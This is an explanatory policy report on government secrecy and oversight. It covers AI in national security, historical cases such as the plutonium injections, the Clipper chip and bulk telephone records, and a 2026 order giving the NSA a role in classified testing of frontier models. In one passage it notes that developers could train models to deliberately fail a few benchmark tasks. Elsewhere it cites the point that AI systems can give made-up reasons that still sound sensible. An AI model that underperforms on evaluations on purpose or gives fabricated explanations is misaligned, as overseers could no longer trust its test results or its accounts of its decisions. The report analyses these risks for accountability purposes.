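Congress can demand answers that a court would not get. By law, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees can question officials in closed sessions and cut budgets. For especially sensitive covert operations, the president may limit the first notice to eight people: the party leaders in both chambers, and the chair and senior opposition member of each intelligence committee.

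These legislators get information and can ask questions, but they have much more trouble imposing consequences, because changing a law or a budget takes votes from colleagues who have not heard the briefing. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for anything they say in the chamber. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in a subcommittee. But colleagues can take away the committee seat of a member who speaks out, and the agency may share less afterward.

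The eight-person rule covers covert action, so it does not automatically apply to AI policy. The June order on frontier models does not require any report to Congress either, so officials who brief only a few legislators on which models count as dangerous do so by choice. An open hearing could cover the general approach, and a closed one could cover the tests.

### The government's own AI

Another restriction concerns the government's own use of AI, and its rules depend on the kind of computer system. A *national security system* is one that handles classified information or serves military, intelligence or related purposes. Routine business software such as payroll does not count just because the military runs it.

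Other systems come under memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal. According to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies must also, with limited exceptions, produce a yearly inventory of their AI uses and report any waivers they have granted. A reporter can look through the inventories and ask why a department has exempted one of its systems.

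M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, which had separate rules under Biden's memorandum of October 2024 and its accompanying framework. The framework banned some uses, identified high-impact ones and set minimum safeguards, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy campaign group. Agencies also had to list their high-impact systems every year. They did not have to publish the lists, but anyone could read the framework's prohibitions.

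In June 2026, Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for national security systems and a classified annex. The policy should be consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". The deadline passed in early September, and no public version of the policy seems to have appeared.

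EPIC objects that the new memorandum mentions civil liberties but contains no framework to protect them. That is accurate, though the delayed policy might supply one. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House complained mainly that Biden's document imposed "ideological mandates" that slowed adoption and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. These complaints about Biden's document do not justify withholding its replacement from the public.

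The new memorandum's section on accountability forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance at every level. An agency that keeps a contract with a supplier it would otherwise have to drop must report the exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. These rules do require officials to explain themselves, but only to people above them in the chain of command. Voters can judge the president, who heads that chain, only if they find out what happened.

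### The double black box

Until now, a judge or inspector with the right security clearance has been able to get past the secrecy by reading a document and asking what it means. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former legal adviser at the National Security Council, argues that AI makes a clearance much less useful. In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, the outer box is the secrecy around national security. Inside it are AI systems that are also black boxes, because even their designers often cannot tell why they produced a particular result. She summarises the argument in a Just Security piece, also titled *The Double Black Box*.

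The public cannot watch secret programmes, so it relies on members of congressional committees, judges, inspectors general and government lawyers to do so. Deeks calls them "secrecy surrogates". Suppose an analyst tells an agency lawyer that a building in a war zone is a missile store. The lawyer can ask why, hear about a photograph and an intercepted call, and decide whether the call is convincing. If an AI system makes the identification, the lawyer may get only a confidence score of 0.91. Another system might also give reasons, but Deeks points out that these can be made up and still sound sensible. In either case, the lawyer cannot judge the decision, even with every necessary clearance.

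Secrecy makes AI even harder to scrutinize. Researchers outside government regularly find faults in commercial models by testing them, but they cannot test a classified system. The contractor that built it is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and the public rarely sees the contract.

Deeks thinks this weakens several checks, as she describes in an excerpt from the book, the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*:

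- **Government lawyers** may be unable to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. They therefore cannot tell whether someone collected the data illegally.
- **Congress** already struggles to get access to secret programmes and to understand technical ones. If it does not know that a system contributed to a mistake, it may not know what to investigate.
- **Courts** see few national security cases, lack technical knowledge and tend to defer to the executive.
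- **Senior officials** may approve tools they do not understand. Staff of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence interviewed many officials who freely admitted that they did not grasp basic AI concepts.

She also expects power to move from lawyers to engineers. In an interview with Alan Rozenshtein, another law professor, she described an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, who asked 52 programmers to write software that would enforce a speed limit (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025), in *The Double Black Box*). One group was told to follow the letter of the law, another to follow its intent, and a third to follow detailed specifications. Given the same driving data, their programs issued very different numbers of tickets. Programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding counted as much as three minutes. They would presumably have far more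 to decide when putting the laws of war into code, and in a classified system hardly anyone would know that an engineer had made those choices.

It is also hard to know whom to blame when something goes wrong. After a drone strike that kills civilians, outsiders may not know whether the military or the CIA carried it out. If AI was involved, the people who built the system, those who chose its data and those who relied on it could also be to blame. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability". It is an extreme version of Bovens's problem of many hands.

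Rozenshtein objected that humans are black boxes too, and often give false reasons for what they did without realising it. Deeks replied that Congress can keep questioning an official until the answers make sense, which is harder to do with a machine. Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, raised a similar doubt at a panel on the book, covered in Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. He asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, is really different in kind from the other secret techniques that intelligence agencies use.

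How well an inspector can scrutinise an AI system probably depends on whether anyone can check its results. An inspector can test a system that recognises missile launchers without understanding how it works, provided that the agency hands over good test data, such as a thousand photographs with known answers. It is much harder to test a system that predicts which people will become dangerous, because an agency that detains someone never learns what that person would have done. Deeks's argument is strongest for the predictive system.

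### Patel's criticisms

Faiza Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, accepts Deeks's diagnosis but is more sceptical about the forces that Deeks hopes will limit the damage (Patel (2025), *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*). Deeks would have the executive report to Congress on AI much as it does on covert action or the use of force. Patel replies that such reports assume a distinct event, such as an operation or a troop deployment. An AI system that supports commanders may run all day and contribute to thousands of small decisions, so someone first has to define which ones to report to Congress. She also doubts that members and their staff could evaluate the reports.

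Patel is equally doubtful about two other checks. Deeks expects the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance to ask about a system's training data and error rates, but Patel is not convinced it would unless Congress made the government disclose them. Deeks also counts technology companies as a possible check on government, which Patel finds hard to believe when the companies are promoting AI as essential to national security and warning against regulation.

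She would also have liked to know what Deeks thinks of the executive branch's own rules. A 2023 Pentagon directive, for instance, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but gives no guidance on what is appropriate or who decides.

Deeks came closest to replying at the panel in September 2025, two months after the review. She said that companies seemed to have lost interest in the ethics of technology since she began writing, and that she had become more pessimistic about them as a check. She and Patel now largely agree on this point. The June 2026 memorandum weakens the check further, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. The military has reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off its software during a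 war. But the requirement also removes one of the few ways an outsider could object to how the government uses AI.

One of Patel's own proposals is also outdated. She suggested publishing summaries of the inventories that the October 2024 memorandum required, but less than a year later, Trump had rescinded the memorandum.

### One threshold, two routes

Deeks and Patel mostly discuss AI that the government uses, but a similar problem arises when officials judge a company's model in secret. Suppose Congress requires a government review before the release of any AI model capable of serious cyberattacks, and lets the executive branch decide which models qualify. Officials prepare fifty simulated break-ins and decide that a model needs review if it completes at least thirty without human help. The table shows how this threshold would be handled under two procedures. The civilian one is ordinary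 rulemaking, and the classified one is based partly on the June 2026 order, which gives the decision on covered frontier models to the director of the NSA.

| Step | Civilian rule | Classified determination |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | The Commerce Department publishes the threshold, the kinds of task and its reasons | NSA staff choose the tasks and the threshold |
| 2. Objections | Anyone can comment for sixty days | Other agencies comment, and perhaps a few large developers |
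| 3. Decision | The department publishes the final rule and answers the main objections | The director signs a classified document |
| 4. Use | A developer can estimate its score before it submits a model | The NSA tests the model and tells the developer whether it needs review |
| 5. Challenge | A developer sues, and both sides argue from a public record | A developer sues, and the judge may read the record without the developer |
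| 6. Revision | The department publishes a new proposal and takes new comments | The director changes the threshold, and the public need not know |

Suppose a small company sells an AI tool that helps hospitals find weaknesses in their own networks. The tool scores 33. Eight of the tasks it completes are checks that defensive software performs every day, and without them it would score only 25. A large rival helped officials design the test.

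Under the civilian rule, the company sees the problem in advance and files a comment asking the department to drop the eight tasks. The department has to give a reason if it keeps them. Under the classified determination, the company learns by letter that its tool needs review. It does not know its score or which tasks mattered, so it cannot explain what is wrong with the test. It may also never learn that its rival was involved in the process.

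A citizen can read the proposed civilian rule and the comments on it, add their own, and ask candidates for Congress whether the threshold of thirty is too high. If the determination is classified, the citizen can file a FOIA request, but the agency will probably refuse it and may not even confirm or deny that a threshold exists. The citizen can still vote, but with little information for judging candidates on the issue.

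A judge hearing the company's case against the civilian rule can compare its objection with the department's answer and strike down the rule if the answer makes no sense. The judge in the classified case might still read the full file in private, but nobody has told the judge about the eight routine checks because the company does not know about them. If the government claims the state secrets privilege, the judge may not be able to decide the case at all. If Congress had put the review under export-control law, the company could not have made its main argument.

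A legislator on the commerce committee could hold a public hearing on the civilian rule, invite the small company and propose a different threshold. A member of the intelligence committee might learn more about the classified rule than anyone learns from the public one, including the exact tasks and how well foreign models do on them. That member could press the director hard, but could not ask the small company whether the tasks were sensible.

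The NSA would have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published the exact tasks, attackers could learn which methods American officials fear most, and developers could train their models to fail a few of them. But preventing these problems doesn't require a secret threshold. A developer who knows the limit is 30 but has never seen the tasks would find it difficult to aim for 29. American export rules have worked roughly this way for decades. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that officials published the encryption key length or computing performance at which controls applied, and kept their assessment methods classified.

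Under Obama's classification order, when only a small part of a document is secret, officials are supposed to put that part in a classified addendum "whenever practicable" and leave the rest open. The June order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but it does not forbid an unclassified account of which capabilities matter or how many models the NSA has reviewed. The small company could make most of its case with that information, but the officials whose test it wants to criticise mainly decide whether to release any of it.

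## What happened to accountability in earlier security programmes?

The officials who ran America's nuclear programme, encryption controls and collection of telephone records could also decide how much their critics learned. Enough has since become public about all three to establish who made the decisions, who could find out about them, what harm the secrecy did or prevented, and what restored scrutiny.

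### Atomic energy

In October 1945, the Truman administration backed a War Department bill that would have kept atomic research closely tied to the military. Several senators objected to treating atomic energy purely as a weapon, and the Senate gave the subject to a special committee under Senator Brien McMahon. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a commission of five civilians, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of atomic energy and created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in Congress to oversee it. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) recounts the Joint Committee's history.

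Much of the field stayed secret under civilian control. While the bill was in committee, senators added a liaison committee for the armed forces and a secrecy clause that the historian Alex Wellerstein calls "draconian" in his blog chronology *Liminal 1946* (2013). The clause created a category called "restricted data", which covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel to generate power. Unlike Obama's classification order, the act covered information even if the government did not own, control or help produce it. Physics World quotes Wellerstein's point that the act could be read to mean that nuclear weapons information is "born secret", whoever produces it. On that reading, a bomb design that a physicist worked out privately would be restricted data even before the physicist told anyone.

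Courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows the government to block publication of nuclear weapons information drawn from unclassified sources. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb based on such sources. Others published similar information first, and the case ended without a final ruling.

By Bovens's measure, the joint committee was about as strong as an accountability forum can be. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", wording that Congress later copied for the intelligence committees. Its members could question officials about pending decisions, and from 1951 some of those decisions had to wait before the committee for thirty days, which gave Congress time to block them. Its senators held the hearings on new commissioners, and in 1958 they accepted John McCone as AEC chairman only after he assured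 them that he shared their view of how to run the agency.

Legislators outside the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned much less. Stuart Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out by joining the joint committee in 1971. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of the joint committee in 1961, found that it tended to settle important questions by negotiating with the executive, without public debate. Its members also shared the goal of developing nuclear power, so the few legislators with full information were mostly enthusiasts of the technology.

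This became a problem when people began to worry about reactor safety. The pressure for change came largely from people who had never seen a classified file. Critics complained that the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress replaced it with separate agencies. The same year, Congress passed a bill by Symington requiring the joint committee's members to report annually to both chambers, in open session as far as possible, according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974). In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster" for the industry, and Congress abolished the committee a year later.

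### The plutonium files

The medical records of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) show how officials used secrecy when few outsiders could check on them. During and just after the Second World War, doctors working for the bomb project injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn how the body excretes it. They did not expect the patients to benefit. In December 1946, one of the project's medical officers recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because the declassification rules allowed it. An AEC official blocked the release the following February, warning of "a devastating lawsuit".

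In 1994 President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate. The committee's *The AEC's Reaction* found that two division directors at a government laboratory had told the AEC in July 1947 that releasing the reports would not harm national interests, but the AEC still refused to release them. That year its general manager also wrote new rules requiring that experiments on patients have some prospect of helping them and that the patients give informed consent. Officials would declassify earlier experiments only if they met these conditions. None of the seventeen injections given before the rules met them, so rules meant to protect patients became a reason to hide what doctors had done to them. The main scientific report on the injections, which other laboratories used to set safety procedures, was not available to the public until 1971, even though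 the joint committee was overseeing the AEC that entire time.

The injections were not an isolated case. Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994) quotes a 1947 memo in which the AEC told staff to classify papers on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The *ACHRE Report* (1995), the final report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, found that AEC officials publicly said secrecy should be limited to national security while privately citing lawsuits and public relations as reasons for it. Some of the rules on what to keep secret were also secret. Researchers used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants.

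The committee accepted that some secrecy was justified, and found that since about 1950 officials had very rarely classified the existence of human radiation research. It objected partly that information officials had good reason to protect in one decade often stayed secret for several more because nobody reviewed it. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that full details of 250 deliberate releases of radiation near Pueblo lands in New Mexico did not come out until 1994.

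In 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at *The Albuquerque Tribune*, identified several of the patients who had been injected with plutonium, and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary then pushed for the files to be opened. Nearly half a century after the injections, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments recommended apologies, and compensation in some cases, but it could not promise that nothing similar would happen again. Environmental law now requires agencies to tell the public before they release radiation, but the committee warned that secrecy can undermine those procedures.

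None of this shows that the government should have published bomb designs. Spies passed American designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, but secrecy may well have slowed other countries down. People argued from the start about what to keep secret. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes nine young physicists who wrote a manuscript to make the point that scientific secrecy was futile. Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021) follows the argument to the present. In a review of the book, Shapin stresses that the framework built around the bomb grew into the apparatus of the modern security state.

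### Dahl's case against guardians

Nuclear strategy was so technical that many people thought it best to leave it to experts. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this idea *guardianship*, rule by a small minority who are supposedly the only people qualified. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that nuclear decisions had already escaped democratic control.

Dahl pointed out that guardians would need more than technical skill, which is the easiest requirement to meet. They would also need moral knowledge, to understand what the public good is, and virtue, which he defined as the ability and will to pursue it. A planner who knows exactly how many people would die if a missile hit an air base outside a city must still judge whether deterring a war justifies threatening to kill them, and a physics degree doesn't help much with that judgment.

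Voters delegate technical work all the time, but they can only take it back from people who do it badly if they have some idea of what those people are doing. This holds even though, as a defender of guardianship could reply, most voters know very little about missiles and an elected president appoints the planners. The AEC's doctors presumably knew a great deal about plutonium, but they needed somebody outside the programme to ask whether they should be injecting it into patients.

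Some of the conflict between nuclear weapons and democracy may be unavoidable. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren distinguishes the limits on democracy imposed by the weapons themselves from those that come from assumptions about strategy, and concludes that no strategy makes the two sufficiently compatible. The public cannot debate a launch in the few minutes available, but that time pressure does not excuse the AEC for keeping medical reports secret for decades.

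### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had a near monopoly on it until the 1970s, when banks and other businesses began to need it too. The NSA, whose job includes reading foreign communications, took an interest in the encryption these businesses would get.

The government adopted a public encryption standard in 1977. The NSA had persuaded its designers at IBM to accept a fairly short key, and had helped with some internal tables whose design principles stayed secret. Outsiders worried that the key was too short, and for years they also suspected that the tables hid a weakness. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, published a new method of attack and found that the tables resisted it remarkably well. One of IBM's designers later explained that the company had known about the method and had kept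 quiet at the NSA's request. The short key, however, was a weakness. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine that could find a key in under three days.

The government also controlled exports of encryption as though it were a weapon. Jarvis and Martin explain in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that this affected Americans too, because manufacturers often sold the same product at home and abroad, with encryption weak enough to export. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys of the 1990s, which attackers could exploit.

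By 1992 the FBI feared that strong encryption would give criminals "an electronic sanctuary". In 1993 Clinton proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while two federal agencies each stored half of every chip's key. Police with a court order could collect both halves and listen. This was a serious attempt at compromise, since neither agency could decrypt a call alone, and police already needed a court order for a wiretap. The main doubt was whether people could trust the government to keep to those terms.

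Congress had tried to keep this kind of decision in civilian hands. Kammer (1994) told senators in *Statement of Raymond G. Kammer* that a 1987 law made his agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, responsible for standards to protect unclassified government computers. But the NSA designed Clipper's cipher, and documents obtained by campaigners suggested the NSA had also dominated the development of civilian standards. According to Crypto Museum, the cipher was classified, so researchers could not examine it in the usual way until 1998.

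The administration did let five outside cryptographers inspect the cipher, and they reported no serious problem with it. They had still reported only on the cipher in 1994, when Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher who was free to choose what to test, examined a device that used the same system. The device attached a code to each message so that police could identify the key, but the check on this code was so short that a user could forge one by trial and error in under an hour. Criminals could therefore have used the government's own strong encryption while preventing the police from reading their messages.

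Clipper had opponents in both parties. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes a coalition against it of technical experts, privacy advocates and industry leaders. Others challenged the export rules in court. Daniel Bernstein had written Snuffle, a short program that used a freely exportable kind of function to encrypt messages. The State Department would not let him publish it without a licence, so he sued in 1995 with the EFF's support. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech, and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment, partly because they set no time limit for decisions and allowed no judicial review. Phil Karn lost his challenge before another judge. A textbook containing encryption code had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas through bookshops, but the State Department classed a disk with the same code as a defence article. The judge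 called the matter a "political question" and dismissed the case.

In late 1996 Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's list of munitions to the Commerce Department. Patel found the new rules "even less friendly to speech" than the old ones, which shows that moving a security control to a civilian department does not guarantee more openness. The rules did not loosen much until January 2000, when the Commerce Department let companies export most commercial encryption after a single technical review and let programmers put source code online if they notified the government.

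Jarvis and Martin studied why key escrow, the policy behind Clipper, failed. They asked 55 people for interviews, and just over a fifth agreed. They concluded that the deciding factor was industry's argument that the policy would hold back the American technology sector abroad. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited because former officials may still be unable to discuss classified matters and everybody involved had a reputation to defend.

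If they are right, this is a fairly clear example of desecuritisation. It fits Wæver's view that reformers have to stop arguing in security terms, since the companies talked about sales. It also fits Bigo's warning about routines, because the government continued in private after losing the open argument. The EFF notes that from 2000 the NSA covertly tried to insert weaknesses into encryption standards, and the public got confirmation only from the 2013 leaks. The government's case is harder to assess, because there is no good count of the investigations that strong encryption has since defeated.

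### Telephone records

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Bush renewed the authorisation every month or so until 2006, when the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, began approving the programme under section 215 of the Patriot Act.

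Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The government argued, and the court accepted, that this covered nearly every call record in the country. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) rejects this reading on four grounds:

- The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them.
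- "Relevant" loses its meaning if it covers everybody's calls.
- The statute did not let officials order companies to hand over new records every day.
- It let the FBI collect records, and the NSA is not the FBI.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act was public, but nobody could have learned from reading it that the government was collecting their call records. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approved the programme, heard only from government lawyers. It issued detailed orders, but none of its judges wrote an opinion explaining why the programme was legal until August 2013, seven years after the first approval. The telephone companies knew about the programme, but none had challenged an order by then.

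Some legislators knew too. Congress extended section 215 twice while the programme was running, and members could attend classified briefings. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden of the intelligence committee warned that Americans would be angry to learn how the government had interpreted the law, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, and added, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but could not say so publicly. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board refused to treat the two extensions as approval by Congress, because voters cannot hold representatives responsible for a law whose meaning is secret.

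The programme had internal limits. Before an analyst could search for a phone number, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then see that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each person called a hundred others and none of the lists overlapped, a single search would reach about a million people.

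Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents on the programme to *The Guardian*, which published the story in June 2013. A group of senators then asked the oversight board to investigate. Congress had made the board independent in 2007, but it had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, and its chairman had taken office only days before the story appeared. The board's members read classified files and watched the system operate. They could not find "a single instance" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

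According to EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014), all five members of the board agreed that the programme had not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or plots, but only a majority thought it broke the law. The board found no bad faith, so the officials who ran this large programme for years were well-meaning, but no one outside asked them to prove that it worked.

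The board could only make recommendations, and a year later it marked its advice to end the programme as "Not implemented" (Common Dreams, 2015). In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that section 215 did not authorise the programme, and in June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act. The act left the records with the telephone companies and made the government request them using specific search terms. It also let the secret court hear from independent lawyers and required the government to publish the court's significant opinions, at least in part or in summary.

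### Why officials classify too much

In the mid-1990s Congress set up a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan to study government secrecy. Its 1997 report treated secrecy as a form of regulation in which citizens cannot find out what the regulations are or how many exist. According to the Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, officials took about 3.6 million classification actions in 1995, and 1.5 billion pages over 25 years old were still classified. About two million officials and one million people in industry could classify information, most of them by copying markings from earlier documents or following a guide.

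The incentives all favoured classification, because an official may lose their career for releasing something harmful but will probably never hear about a document they classified needlessly. The commission wrote that accountability for such decisions "barely exists". It also thought that excessive secrecy made real secrets less safe, because people stop respecting classification stamps when they see them too often.

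Secrecy can keep even presidents uninformed. From 1946, the army's VENONA project decoded Soviet messages that exposed spies inside the American government. The Soviets soon learned of the project from one of their spies. The Moynihan Commission's *Secrecy* finds that President Truman apparently never learned of it, and he kept dismissing accusations that the messages supported. The public heard nothing until the 1980s and spent years arguing about Soviet espionage without the best evidence.

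The commission wanted Congress to pass a classification law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the harm. Its members introduced a bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*, but Congress did not enact it. The government eventually set up a national declassification centre, which the commission had also proposed. Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, told Congress that most of the recommendations had never been carried out.

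### How far these cases can be trusted as a guide

People study secret programmes mostly when something has gone wrong. People rarely leak documents to show that a programme is lawful and works well, and a programme's success may be why it stays secret. The Moynihan Commission could cite codebreaking in the Second World War and the secret diplomacy before Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972 as successes of secrecy, but most of the recent wartime successes were still classified. Three bad cases are therefore weak evidence of how often secrecy goes wrong.

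Failures can also stay hidden, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. If Welsome had worked on another story, the plutonium patients might have been known only by code numbers for longer.

Comparing two large programmes exposed by Snowden's leaks avoids much of the problem. Under the second, the NSA collected the emails and calls of foreigners abroad with help from American companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board investigated both with the same access. In July 2014 it reported that the second programme had been valuable and that its core was lawful, though it had concerns about Americans whose messages the NSA picked up along the way. Both programmes had been secret, and officials had defended both as essential. It took an independent inspection to show how they differed. The comparison supports inspecting secret programmes more than it supports abolishing them.

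The cases are more useful for showing how long a correction takes and who starts it.

| | Plutonium injections | Clipper chip | Bulk telephone records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | AEC officials and medical advisers | The White House, with the FBI and NSA | The president, later a secret court |
| What outsiders could see | Almost nothing | The proposal, but not the cipher | The statute, but not its interpretation |
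| Time until the public knew | More than twenty years for the main report | None | About twelve years |
| Who forced the issue | A reporter and a cabinet secretary | Researchers, companies and campaigners | A leaker, then the board, a court and Congress |

Clipper, the only one of the three programmes that the government announced, lasted just a few years. Its opponents could argue against it from the start, even though part of it was secret. In the other two cases, people with clearances knew about the programme for years and changed little. A secret forum can evidently be well informed and still depend on outsiders to bring about change.

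Advanced AI resembles encryption more than nuclear weapons in that private companies build it and sell it to the public. Outside researchers can therefore test a released model, much as Blaze tested his device, but they cannot test a classified threshold. Nuclear programmes also depend on rare materials that a government can lock up, whereas AI depends on scarce chips, which a government can partly control, and on ideas and software that spread much as encryption did.

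Companies are a less reliable safeguard than the encryption case suggests. Software firms fought the export rules because they were losing customers. Telephone companies quietly handed over records for years, with no apparent loss to themselves. An AI developer might resist or comply, depending on whether a secret rule hurts its own products or a rival's.

The slowest corrections would be of little use for AI. When the public learned about the telephone programme after twelve years, the NSA was still searching the same kind of records in much the same way. But if a classified rule about AI models stayed hidden for that long, every model it was written for would be out of use by the time the public learned of it.

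## What happened when the US National Security Agency was given a lead role in reviewing AI models?

In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA director the final say on which AI models the government should examine before release. Until then, a small civilian unit called CAISI had done most federal testing of commercial models, and it had no power to block a model's release. Officials have kept the new procedure secret, but much of what happened can be reconstructed from the president's order, letters from legislators and filings in a lawsuit.

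### The civilian testers

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer.

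Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the name change in June 2025. NIST (2025) described the renamed centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the unit stayed at NIST and continued testing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, reported that many of the other leading developers agreed in May 2026 to share their models. It also passed on a suggestion by policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers could give CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, which would have needed no new law.

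By then CAISI had completed about forty evaluations but published only some of them. In late 2024, CAISI and its British counterpart published tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. After CAISI was renamed, its best-known reports were about Chinese models, including two on DeepSeek's.

The unit was also weak. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, later wrote in a letter that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer, Anthropic (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head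 of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). NIST's director has also served as the unit's acting head since then.

White House officials were taking a closer interest in CAISI before the order. In about April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information.

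### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed the order on June 2. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a classified test and a voluntary procedure for using it. They had to consult the Commerce Department, which was to act through NIST. The White House published the full text, which does not mention CAISI.

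Section 3(a) requires the agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order's next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult several other officials but makes the final decision. Readers disagree about which determination this is. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean whether a given model meets the threshold. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took it to mean when to share an assessment with developers and researchers. The wording could also mean that the director sets the threshold. It is odd for an order's central power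 to be this unclear, and a public rulemaking would probably have exposed the problem within days.

Section 3(b) of the order describes a voluntary procedure for early access. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The public may wait longer, because the order does not limit how long those partners can have the model before everyone else. Press accounts often leave out this stage and describe the period as 30 days before public release.

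The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" to receive early access to a model, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps whoever gets it first, so a power company that has it a month before criminals do can repair its systems in time. Under another clause, officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. But early access is also commercially valuable, and the order contains no criteria for choosing who receives it.

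Section 3(c) of the order Trump signed provides that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models.

Hickok, who heads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects mainly that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch on Congress's behalf. She also writes that nobody can use freedom-of-information requests to get the test or its results. She is probably right about the test, since the order makes it classified, but section 3(b) does not label the voluntary procedure as classified.

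### CAISI after the order

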